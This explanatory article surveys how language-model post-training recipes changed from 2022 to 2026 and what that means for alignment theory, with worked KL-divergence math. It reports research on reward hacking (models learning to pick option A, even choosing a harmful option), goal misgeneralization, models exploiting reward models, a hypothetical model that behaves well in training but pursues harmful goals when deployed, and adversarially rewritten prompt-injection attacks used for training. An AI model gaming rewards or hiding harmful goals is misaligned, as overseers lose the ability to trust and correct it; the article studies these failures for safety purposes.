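# Alignment theory when training methods keep changing

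## How language models are trained and what alignment theory tries to predict

AI alignment is the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers in the theoretical part of the field start from a description of how a developer trains a model and try to predict what the finished model will do, including in situations the training never covered. For large language models, that description keeps changing. Developers use a training recipe (the ordered stages, data, objectives and algorithms) to turn a model that only continues text into a product, and the recipes of 2026 differ considerably from those of 2022.

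One theorem illustrates the difficulty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proved the claim in its title. The KL penalty, which penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, was then a standard part of fitting models to human preferences. In alignment research, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) used the result to reason about what such training does to a model that predicts text. In September 2026, Fan's *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* applied the same mathematics to training on human preferences and training on checkable answers, and used it to interpret reasoning models in the style of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

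Fan states the key assumption that the coefficient β, which sets the strength of the penalty, is greater than zero. But many developers of reasoning models had by then set it to zero. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system for training such models, drops the penalty as unnecessary, on the ground that a reasoning model can move far from its starting point anyway. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, lists several more projects that did the same. The theorem's solution contains the reward divided by β, so at β = 0 there is no solution of that form. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to those models unless something else in their training has the same effect as the penalty, which would need a separate argument.

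### The stages of training

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts the next token well across a large general corpus. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026), this corpus often contains 5 to 50 trillion tokens of web pages, books and code. A pretrained model is good at continuing text and not much else. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further, answers in two sentences and stops. Post-training is everything done after pretraining to produce this difference.

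Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, but the data are pairs of prompts and responses, and the loss is computed only on the response tokens. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the standard recipe of 2022, used roughly ten thousand examples at this stage, and Tülu 3 used about a million two years later.

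Imitation needs someone to write good responses, but it is often easier to recognise a good response than to write one. Developers therefore have people (or, increasingly, other AI systems) compare two responses to the same prompt, and train a reward model to give responses scores that predict these comparisons. In the usual version, the predicted probability that response 1 beats response 2 depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_1$ and $r_2$. This probability is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

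In the reinforcement learning step that follows, the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. When the reward model is fitted to human preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A persistent problem with RLHF is over-optimization. Because the reward model is a proxy, past some point higher scores no longer bring better responses, or bring worse ones. The KL penalty is a common but limited defence. As *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, it restricts how far the model can follow a faulty proxy but does not repair the proxy.

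Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a fixed reference model. DPO is derived from the same penalized objective as RLHF, so β still appears in its loss function.

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so no proxy is needed. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward when the final number matches the correct answer or the code passes its tests. According to Lambert, the main difficulty in RLHF is over-optimization, while in RLVR it is whether the gains carry over to other tasks.

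Distillation trains one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student generates a response and the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it. Training then makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. Several developers now use this to merge specialist models into one. A developer may use most of these methods on a single model, in varying order, and the emphasis has changed roughly once a year. According to Lambert, it moved from SFT in 2023 to DPO, then to RLVR, and then to training for multi-step agentic work in 2026.

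### Policies and KL divergence

Alignment theory usually describes the model as a policy, because that description fits all of these stages. A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The base policy $\pi_0$ is the model before the training stage being discussed, so the base policy for an RLVR run may already have been through SFT.

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its base:

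$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence between the new policy and the old one is an average over responses drawn from the new policy. The quantity averaged is the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under the new policy than under the old. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

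Suppose the base policy answers a question correctly with probability 0.3. Conditioning it on being correct means discarding the wrong responses and scaling up the rest so that their probabilities sum to one. Each remaining response becomes 1/0.3 times as likely, so the average logarithm of this ratio, which is the KL divergence from the base policy, is ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats. This is the smallest divergence possible for a policy that always answers the question correctly. If the base policy were correct only one time in a thousand, the minimum would be about 6.9 nats.

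Swapping the two policies in the formula would make the divergence in this example infinite, because the base policy assigns a total probability of 0.7 to responses that the new policy never produces. The divergence also depends on the prompts, so an average of 1.2 nats over one set of prompts does not measure how far the policy has moved on other prompts.

### Inner alignment and goal misgeneralization

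Inner alignment is the question of whether the goals a model learns match the objective developers trained it on. Whether that objective was the right one is a separate question. The best-documented kind of mismatch is goal misgeneralization, which *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) defines as an agent remaining competent on unfamiliar inputs but pursuing an unintended goal. In the standard example, researchers trained an agent on video game levels where a coin always lay at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end.

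Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a version for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with four options, and in the training set they always put the correct answer at option A. They then used reinforcement learning to reward choosing the correct option, with a small additional reward for format. Every label was correct, but a model earned the same reward for solving the problem as for picking A without reading the problem.

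After this training, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on a test set with shuffled answer positions fell from 0.82 to 0.31, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing, while the share of items on which it chose A rose from 0.26 to 0.94. An AI judge found that on about two thirds of the test items, Qwen2.5-3B's written reasoning supported the correct answer, but the model then chose a wrong option, usually A. The model had therefore not simply lost its ability to do the mathematics. Larger Qwen2.5 models trained with the same reward mostly did not learn the shortcut.

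"Pick A" is a minimal goal and might be better called a habit, but it carried over to a choice between a harmful option and honest work. After the biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. This test used one prompt and one small model, so it is evidence about how broadly a position habit can apply, not about the model's values.

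The reason the reward could not prevent this is general. Reinforcement learning maximizes an average,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of training prompts and $R$ the reward. Change the policy as much as you like on prompts that never occur in $D$, and $J$ stays exactly where it was. Two policies with the same training reward can therefore behave in opposite ways elsewhere. Something other than the reward has to decide between them, and AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, identifies it as the model's inductive biases: the leanings that come from the architecture, the optimizer, the order of the data and the rest of the set-up. The case that worries alignment researchers most is a model that behaves just as its developers want throughout training and pursues harmful goals once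 deployed. By construction, its training reward would look fine.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that the results of reinforcement learning can depend heavily on the behaviour a model has already learned. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues used SFT to make a small model behave as an even mixture of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses questions labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. Reinforcement learning on label A alone then raised accuracy there from 0.40 to 0.63 and cut accuracy on label B from 0.40 to zero. The model could still answer the questions, but training had selected Alice, who refuses those labelled B.

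The paper models this as a mixture of policies, where policy $i$ has weight $w_i$ and average training reward $r_i$. The weights are a softmax over a set of parameters, one per policy, which are trained by gradient ascent. The gradient for policy $i$'s parameter is $w_i(r_i - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Policies that earn less than the best available reward shrink toward zero weight. Among policies tied for the best reward, the one that earlier training made more probable has the larger gradient, so its lead grows. Real models are not mixtures of clearly separate policies, and the paper offers its construction as an existence proof rather than a picture of natural failures. Still, it gives a concrete reason why changing an early stage of training could alter the finished model's behaviour even if the final reward stayed the same.

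### Guarantees, empirical laws and accounts of mechanism

Theoretical results about training come in three kinds, and a new recipe threatens each of them differently.

A guarantee is a theorem: if the assumptions hold, so does the conclusion. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove one about learning from preferences. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of true quality across responses, $K$ the KL divergence from the base policy, $M$ the number of comparisons in the preference data, and $p$ the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Then the gain in true quality is at most

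$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

however the developer fits the reward model. With plenty of data, a policy 1.2 nats from its base can gain at most about 1.55σ. (Keeping exactly the best 30% of normally distributed responses costs the same 1.2 nats and gains about 1.16σ, so the bound is not tight at that point.) The price is in the assumptions, among them that true quality follows a normal distribution, independently for each response, and that the base policy chooses without regard to it. Guarantees don't expire, but they can stop applying. Lambert gives an example from distillation, where an older theorem about imitation bounds how a student's mistakes compound over a long sequence. It counts whether the student's action matches the teacher's, yes or no, whereas training on language models usually compares whole distributions over tokens, so Lambert treats the bound as an analogy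 only.

An empirical law is a curve that fits measurements. The best-known one here is from Gao and colleagues (2023), who used a fixed reward model as a stand-in for true human judgement and plotted its score against KL divergence. As Aouad and colleagues describe it, the score first rises like the square root of the divergence, then levels off and falls. Aouad and colleagues also ran experiments and found that a curve of the form their theorem suggests explained 97 to 99% of the variation. A fit like that is good evidence about set-ups similar to the ones measured, but it doesn't come with a list of assumptions to check against a new training method, so the only real test is to measure again.

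A mechanistic account predicts behaviour from the process that produces it. Brown and Young trained small agents to seek objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, many of them in two stages with different goals, and then offered them pairs of objects they had not met together. Values from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Their method tracks a few hidden variables, simulates how each stage of training would shift them, and predicts the agent's choices with good accuracy, including for types of pipeline not used in fitting it. Because the training recipe is an input to the theory, the theory can account for changes in the recipe. It is unknown whether anything so simple governs the goals of a large language model, and experiments on agents in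 mazes can't settle the question.

Theorists can respond to changing training methods in three ways. First, they can model the pipeline that developers currently use. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) builds its theory around a learned reward that becomes less reliable as the policy moves, and around the approximate KL estimates that training code computes. Second, they can look for results that make assumptions only about the training inputs or the finished model. One such result, in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), limits how much the gap between measured and true reward can change under any method that controls KL divergence from the base policy, provided the errors in the measured reward are bounded. Third, they can ask developers to train in ways that are easier to analyse, or at least to keep better records. AISI's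 agenda includes the question of what minimal logging during training would let researchers detect afterwards that a model had developed an optimization process of its own.

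## What changed in post-training from 2022 to 2026 and what stayed the same

The technical reports that developers publish with their models are the main record of how post-training recipes have changed. Some leading developers disclose little, so this record mostly covers models with downloadable weights. Five points are useful for comparing reports: where the reward comes from, which algorithm updates the model, the number and order of training stages, what keeps the policy near a reference policy, and how the developer combines skills such as mathematics and coding in one model.

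DeepSeek's step from V3.2 to V4 shows why it helps to examine the components of post-training separately. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the new pipeline largely mirrored the old one, except that on-policy distillation replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning. The list of stages barely changed, but V3.2's last stage trained it with a reward, while V4's trained it to match the probabilities of other models, its teachers. A theory of how reinforcement learning shapes a model's goals would now apply directly to the teachers, but only indirectly to V4.

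The date of a document also matters, because developers can change their methods before they release a model. The white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), published in December, describes reinforcement learning in many environments as the method for all three models in the family. NVIDIA released the largest, Ultra, six months later, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a substantially redesigned pipeline centred on distillation, so the white paper does not give Ultra's final recipe.

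*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) summarizes the major recipes up to June 2026, and the stage lists below for 2022 to 2025 follow it. The survey omits some steps and details. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, it lists distillation immediately after SFT, while NVIDIA's own report includes an RLVR stage and a short warmup between the two. It also omits how each developer handled the KL penalty.

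### From one pipeline to many specialists

OpenAI trained InstructGPT (March 2022) in three steps. It fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations (SFT), fitted a reward model to human comparisons, and then trained the model against that reward model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. For Llama 2 (July 2023), Meta kept these steps but ran the reinforcement learning in several rounds, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Each round started with rejection sampling, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and is trained on the ones the reward model scores highest.

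For Llama 3 (July 2024), Meta dropped online reinforcement learning. In each of six rounds, the developers sampled several responses per prompt, filtered them with a reward model, and trained on the results with SFT and then DPO. No algorithm optimized the reward model's score directly, but picking the best of several responses still favours whatever the reward model overrates. Over-optimization therefore remained possible, through a mechanism that a theory written for PPO doesn't describe. Tülu 3 (November 2024) used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which its paper named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

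DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) made RLVR the main method in post-training. DeepSeek first ran reinforcement learning directly on the pretrained model, with no SFT, and used the resulting model, R1-Zero, to seed reasoning behaviour for the full run. R1 then went through a short "cold-start" SFT, reinforcement learning on reasoning, SFT on filtered samples, and a final round of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several responses to each prompt and scores each response against the group's average. By V3.2 (December 2025), DeepSeek was training six specialists with reinforcement learning, fine-tuning one model on their outputs, and finishing with a single GRPO run on mixed tasks.

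New recipes did not always replace old ones. Olmo 3 came out in the same month as DeepSeek-V3.2 and still followed Tülu 3's order of SFT, then DPO, then RLVR.

### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

Lambert and Timbers trace the characteristic method of 2026, multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters that Xiaomi described in January. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, set out the procedure:

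1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on broad example data. The resulting checkpoint is the starting point for the student and for every teacher.
2. For each domain, train a copy of that checkpoint with whatever reinforcement learning suits it, such as checkable answers for mathematics or running code in a sandbox for software engineering. Freeze these copies. They are the teachers.
3. Draw a batch of prompts from all the domains and have the student respond to each.
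4. Pass each response to the teacher for that prompt's domain. The teacher writes nothing. It only computes the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote.
5. Update the student to bring its probabilities closer to that teacher's, then repeat from step 3 with the updated student.

In the simplest version of step 5, each token $y_t$ gets its own score,

$$A_t = \ln\frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

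where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ the student, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens so far. Suppose the student gave a token probability 0.2. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is ln 3, about 1.1, and training makes the token likelier in that context. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the score is about −2.3 and training makes it less likely. Averaged over the student's own choices at that point, the score is minus the KL divergence from student to teacher, so it has nothing left to teach once the two agree. RLVR usually gives one number for a whole response, which may run to thousands of tokens, and distillation gives one for each.

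Each token's update uses only the ratio at that token, so an early token isn't penalized for leading to later disagreement between the student and its teacher. A theorist who models this stage as minimizing the KL divergence between whole responses is therefore describing a slightly different procedure, though both procedures stop changing the student once it agrees perfectly with its teacher.

Developers also differ in how they compare the student with the teacher. DeepSeek found that scoring only the sampled token gives noisy gradients and often makes training unstable, so for V4, which has more than ten teachers, it compares full distributions over the vocabulary. Ma and colleagues propose using only the teacher's most probable tokens, which takes less compute than using the full distribution. *Micius-Flash* (2026) reverses the usual direction of the divergence. Its loss is large when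 the student gives little probability to a token the teacher rates as likely, whereas the usual loss is large when the student gives high probability to a token the teacher rates as unlikely. A student that can't match its teacher exactly will therefore learn a different approximation in each case.

The KL divergence is also used differently. In RLHF, a KL penalty kept the model close to where it started, whereas MOPD trains the model to reduce its divergence from a teacher. By default, *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) adds an ordinary outcome reward, weighted by α, to the distillation score. If we treat this as a plain reward $R$, the student maximizes $\alpha R$ minus its divergence from the teacher. This is still RLHF's KL-penalized objective, with β = 1/α and the teacher as the reference policy, up to details of how the code normalizes rewards and credits tokens.

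Sometimes the teacher is an earlier checkpoint of the student. For MiMo-V2-Flash, this was the best available teacher for general knowledge and chat, and NVIDIA used Ultra's checkpoint from before distillation to cover areas without a specialist. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes how the later MiMo-V2.5 uses a frozen snapshot of the student as an anchor on prompts where the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar outputs. On those prompts, the snapshot works much like the old penalty.

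### Why developers adopted it

Lambert and Timbers give three reasons for the rise of MOPD. First, when one reinforcement learning run mixes mathematics, code and agentic tasks, improving one skill eventually weakens another. Second, specialist models take few resources to make, and separate teams can build them in parallel. Third, developers had learned by then how to make on-policy distillation work.

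Ma and colleagues tested the first reason directly. They started from one fine-tuned checkpoint of Qwen3-30B-A3B and compared ways of combining mathematics, instruction following and software engineering skills in one model. On their scale, 0 is the starting checkpoint's performance in a domain and 1 is the performance of that domain's specialist model.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.94 |
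| Reinforcement learning on all domains mixed together | 0.88 |
| Combining the specialists' weights by task arithmetic | 0.86 |
| SFT on the specialists' outputs | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 0.78 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 0.33 |

Training one domain after another caused interference. The model kept 98% of the possible gain in instruction following, which came first, but only 57% in mathematics, which came second and got worse during the software stage. Mixed training did much better than the usual complaint about it suggests. Its scores in the three domains were within 0.07 of each other, and it beat MOPD on one of the two mathematics tests. With three domains, then, MOPD has a real but modest advantage over mixed training. Conflicts could well be worse in frontier recipes, which cover many more domains, but that is an extrapolation. Another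 caveat is that most of the researchers work at Xiaomi, which developed MOPD.

MOPD reportedly needed far fewer samples than mixed training. The student reached its teacher's level after about 25,000 samples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while mixed training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. These figures appear to leave out the samples used to train the teachers, so they show that the merging step needs few samples, but not that the whole recipe does.

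Xiaomi claims in its own report that MOPD preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance in every domain. Its results mostly support this, and on one competition mathematics test the student scored 84.4 to its teacher's 82.6. But on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, the student scored only 45.4 to a teacher's 51.7, and its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. Ma and colleagues' later table for the same model omits both of these results because it covers only teachers trained with reinforcement learning.

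There is less measured evidence for the organizational reason, but NVIDIA's experience suggests it mattered. Its developers built the student and the teachers in parallel, and many of the teachers had their own SFT data. The developers found that teachers from substantially different pipelines merged badly. They hypothesize that such a student writes responses unlike the teacher's training data, which makes the teacher's probabilities a poor guide. They addressed this with the warmup, a very light round of SFT on data from the teachers' training before distillation. Ma and colleagues also found that a common starting checkpoint was critical for stable training. What a student learns from a teacher therefore depends on how similar their earlier training was, and a description of the distillation loss alone won't show that.

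### Where the training on values went

In 2022, the last stage of post-training optimized the model against a reward model fitted to human preferences. In several 2026 recipes, developers train a teacher model on preferences and safety, and the released model learns both from that teacher.

Nemotron 3 Ultra went through two rounds of MOPD, and the second round used new teachers that were trained starting from the result of the first. NVIDIA trained one of these teachers for chat, using several iterations of RLHF. It reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, and that substantial failures remained even with reward models that reason before they score. NVIDIA responded by building a larger reward model from Ultra itself. Over-optimization can still happen in this recipe. If it does, it happens while the chat teacher is being trained, and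 the student then learns to match that teacher on chat prompts.

Another of Ultra's teachers specialized in resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a support ticket. NVIDIA used one model to rewrite the attacks until they fooled another model, and kept only those that worked. A program then checked whether the agent in training had made the tool call the attacker wanted, which gave this safety property a verifiable reward. In 2022, the reward would have depended on human comparisons.

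DeepSeek went further with V4 and dropped conventional reward models, which output a single score. For tasks without a checkable answer, the model being trained also judges responses against written rubrics, and DeepSeek trains its judging with reinforcement learning too. The proxy reward therefore changes along with the policy when DeepSeek trains V4's specialists, whereas it stayed fixed in the experiments behind Gao and colleagues' law.

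*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes an explicit separation between agentic and alignment training. The developers train just two experts, one for each, and merge them with MOPD. The question of inner alignment still applies, because a student trained this way might acquire the alignment expert's dispositions or only its behaviour on the prompts used for merging.

### Recipes without it, and the second half of 2026

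According to Lambert and Timbers, three major recipes from the first half of 2026 did not use MOPD. Kimi K2.5 (January), from the Chinese developer Moonshot, went from text-only SFT to joint reinforcement learning on text and images. GLM-5 (February) had three successive stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agentic tasks and general behaviour, with some distillation across stages. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 (June) is the closest of the three to the DeepSeek recipes of 2025. Microsoft trained three specialists with reinforcement learning, used SFT on their outputs to combine their skills, then applied more reinforcement learning. Two of the three recipes still use some form of distillation to move skills between models or stages, so they partly resemble recipes that use MOPD.

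Moonshot used a joint reinforcement learning stage for both *Kimi K2* (2025) and K2.5, then switched to training separate experts for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose weights Kimi (2026) promised by 27 July. The third-party notes in *Kimi K3* list SFT, then nine experts divided by domain and by how long they reason, then MOPD. NVIDIA made a similar change between two versions of Nemotron Super. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from April, reports post-training on a diverse set of reinforcement learning environments. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from October, reports that the next Super used SFT, RLVR, specialist teachers and MOPD, while the smaller Lightning model used only SFT and RLVR.

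Other reports from the autumn keep some of the parts and rearrange them:

- *IQuest-Q1* (2026) merges four teachers, all of them agentic, and caps the score any single token can receive.
- *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) puts on-policy distillation before reinforcement learning, so that rewards have the last word again.
- *Limite 1B* (2026) starts with distillation from a single teacher and then alternates SFT with reinforcement learning. Its developers average the model's weights from before and after SFT to balance the new abilities against what reinforcement learning had taught. They also keep a frozen reference policy.

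MOPD spread quickly in 2026, but training recipes still varied by developer and model size, and the order of stages remained unsettled in November. A theorist therefore could not cover 2026 by modeling a single recipe.

### The components by year

The table compares each component with its entry in the previous column. The reference policy row gives common practice for the year, because lists of stages rarely mention the reference policy.

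| Component | 2022: InstructGPT | 2023: Llama 2 | 2024: Llama 3, Tülu 3 | 2025: DeepSeek-R1, V3.2 | 2026: MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Reward model from human comparisons | Kept, split into helpfulness and safety | Kept in Llama 3 as a filter; Tülu 3 added checkable answers | Changed: mainly checkable answers | Kept for teachers; changed for the student, which learns from teachers' probabilities. DeepSeek dropped single-score reward models |
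| Algorithm | PPO | Kept, with rejection sampling added | Changed: DPO; Llama 3 dropped online reinforcement learning | Changed: GRPO; DeepSeek's recipes have no DPO stage | Kept for teachers; changed to on-policy distillation for the student |
| Number and order of stages | SFT, reward model, reinforcement learning | Changed: repeated rounds | Changed: six rounds (Llama 3); SFT, DPO, RLVR (Tülu 3) | Changed: SFT and reinforcement learning alternate (R1); specialists, SFT, mixed run (V3.2) | Changed: SFT, specialists, distillation; DeepSeek dropped the mixed run |
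| Constraint toward a reference policy | KL penalty | Kept | Changed: reference model inside the DPO loss | Dropped in several reasoning recipes | Changed: distance to a teacher, sometimes the student's earlier self |
| How skills combine | One pipeline for all skills | Kept | Kept | Changed in V3.2: SFT on specialists' outputs, then a mixed run | Changed: MOPD |

Every row of the table changes between 2022 and 2026. Lambert and Timbers think the structure of recipes changed more in the year to June 2026 than in the previous three years. The right-hand side of the table is consistent with that, although dropping PPO in 2024 was arguably as large a change.

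### Do recipes only recombine a few operations?

A sceptic can accept everything in that table and still argue that little has changed. On this view, developers keep rearranging the same few operations, so a theory of those operations would apply to any arrangement.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by who wrote the text the model learns from. Off-policy learning uses text the current model did not produce, such as human demonstrations, another model's solutions or a stored set of comparisons. On-policy learning uses responses freshly sampled from the current model. A language model builds on its own earlier output as it writes, so off-policy learning alone gives it no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy learning provides that practice, but on its own it can improve only things the model already sometimes does.

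A small calculation illustrates the second limit. If a solution needs three unusual steps in a row, and the model takes each with probability 0.1 when it reaches that point, it finds the solution once in a thousand attempts. Sampling 16 responses to the problem during training then has about a 1.6% chance of producing even one success, so rewarding correct answers will rarely reinforce the solution. Training the model to imitate a few worked solutions could raise the probability of each step to 0.5, and the model would then find the solution in one attempt out of eight.

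Zhao and colleagues call the first kind of change support expansion (bringing useful behaviour within reach) and the second policy reshaping (making reachable behaviour more likely). They add a third role, consolidation, for preserving skills and carrying them from one stage or model to the next. In these terms, the history looks much more continuous. InstructGPT's training used SFT for expansion and PPO for reshaping, and R1's training did both twice. V3.2 and V4 both consolidate specialists, V3.2 off-policy and V4 on-policy. The parts of MOPD aren't new either. The work on on-policy distillation that Xiaomi cites dates from 2023 to 2025, and Ma and colleagues describe their contribution as extending it from one teacher to several.

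This is a good argument, but the framework is loose, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. In their scheme, SFT can expand or reshape, reinforcement learning can expand if the guidance is strong enough, and the labels give only a method's dominant role. Nearly any recipe would fit categories this flexible, so the fact that the 2022 and 2026 recipes both fit is weak evidence that they are alike.

The experiment by Ma and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They merged the same specialists in four ways, and the score ranged from 0.33 to 0.94. If the way specialists are combined matters that much for ability at mathematics and software, a theory of the separate operations won't predict the result. The evidence about goals is more limited. The final preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents could also depend considerably on the order of their training stages, but these agents are very small.

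PPO against a reward model and on-policy distillation from a teacher both train a model on its own samples, but PPO aims for high scores and distillation aims for agreement with the teacher. A theorem about KL-penalized reward assumes that particular objective, so knowing that a stage is on-policy isn't enough to tell whether the theorem applies. The sceptic is right about the operations, and a theory of what a model can learn from its own samples would have lasted from 2022 until now, but theories of a particular objective or order of stages would not have.

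### What held throughout

Several features did hold in every finished model above, some with qualifications that a theorist would want to know about.

- **Pretraining came first.** Every recipe starts from a model that has learned to predict a large general corpus. But developers now slip material from later stages in before post-training begins. NVIDIA put Nemotron 3.5 Super through a further 65 billion tokens of software engineering data, about a tenth of it records of agents at work. It then gave identical SFT to checkpoints with and without this extra stage. The standard test set-up showed little difference, but when the model ran inside five other agent programs, the extra stage raised its score on a software benchmark by 8.6 points on average. "The base policy" is a less natural starting point than it was.
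- **Gradient descent did nearly all the learning.** The exact optimizer varies (AdamW for MiMo-V2-Flash, mostly Muon for DeepSeek-V4), and it is one of the sources of inductive bias on AISI's list. Averaging weights, as in Limite 1B, is the main step that isn't gradient descent.
- **Each model imitated text from outside itself.** R1-Zero skipped SFT, but DeepSeek used it only as a step toward R1. The authors of the text have changed, though. InstructGPT learned from human demonstrations. Much of Nemotron 3 Ultra's SFT data came from other developers' models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, so their recipes are indirectly part of Ultra's.
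- **Each model also learned from its own samples**, through PPO, rejection sampling, RLVR or on-policy distillation. Even Llama 3, without online reinforcement learning, trained on its own filtered responses.
- **The training signal covered only the training prompts.** This is as true of distillation as of reward, so a student that matches its teacher on those prompts may still differ from it elsewhere.

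## Checking whether a result's assumptions survive a new recipe

Every component of the training recipe changed between 2022 and 2026, but no single result depends on every component. Whether an older result still applies therefore has to be settled case by case. The check has four steps:

1. Write the result as a list of assumptions and a conclusion. Include the assumptions its authors left unstated because every recipe of the time met them.
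2. Tie each assumption to a component of the recipe: the source of reward, the algorithm, the number and order of stages, the constraint toward a reference policy, or the way the developer combines skills.
3. Look up those components in the new recipe.
4. Restate what still follows. If an assumption fails, ask whether something else in the new recipe does the same job, and treat that as a new claim that needs its own argument.

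Step 4 is the easiest to skip, but concluding that "the theorem is obsolete" or "the theorem is still true" isn't enough to know what to expect of the new model.

### The KL-penalty theorem, taken apart

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* makes a good first case because its proof is short. The policy $\pi$ starts from a base policy $\pi_0$, and training maximizes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

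Now define a target policy by multiplying each base probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by the total $Z$, so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta[\ln \pi^*(y) - \ln \pi_0(y) + \ln Z]$. Put this into the objective and the $\pi_0$ terms cancel, leaving

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

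The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. The expression for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and the trained policy as the posterior.

Suppose three possible answers have base probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 1, and let β = 1. Multiplying the rewarded answers' probabilities by $e$, about 2.72, gives weights of 0.7, 0.54 and 0.27. Dividing by their sum, 1.52, gives optimal probabilities of about 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. The two rewarded answers keep their 2:1 ratio from the base policy because their rewards are equal.

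The proof uses these assumptions:

| Assumption | Component | What to look for in a new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| β is greater than zero | Constraint toward a reference policy | Whether the loss includes the penalty, and its coefficient |
| The reward is a fixed function of the response | Source of reward | Whether the scorer stays frozen during training |
| The reference policy is fixed | Number and order of stages | Which checkpoint it is, and whether the developer replaces it during the run |
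| The divergence runs from the policy to the reference | Algorithm | The direction of the KL term and how the code estimates it |
| Training gets close to the optimum | Algorithm | How long training runs, and whether the model can represent the optimum |

The last assumption needs the most care because the theorem describes an objective, while people want to know about a trained model. The paper notes that a language model may be unable to represent the posterior. The equation for $J_\beta$ still holds for every policy, so the best policy a model can represent is the one with the smallest divergence to $\pi^*$, though it may be a poor approximation.

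Checking β alone isn't enough, because the reward assumption can fail even when the penalty is in place. DeepSeek-V4's specialists, for example, judge some of their own responses, and training changes how they judge, so there is no fixed $r$ to put into the formula.

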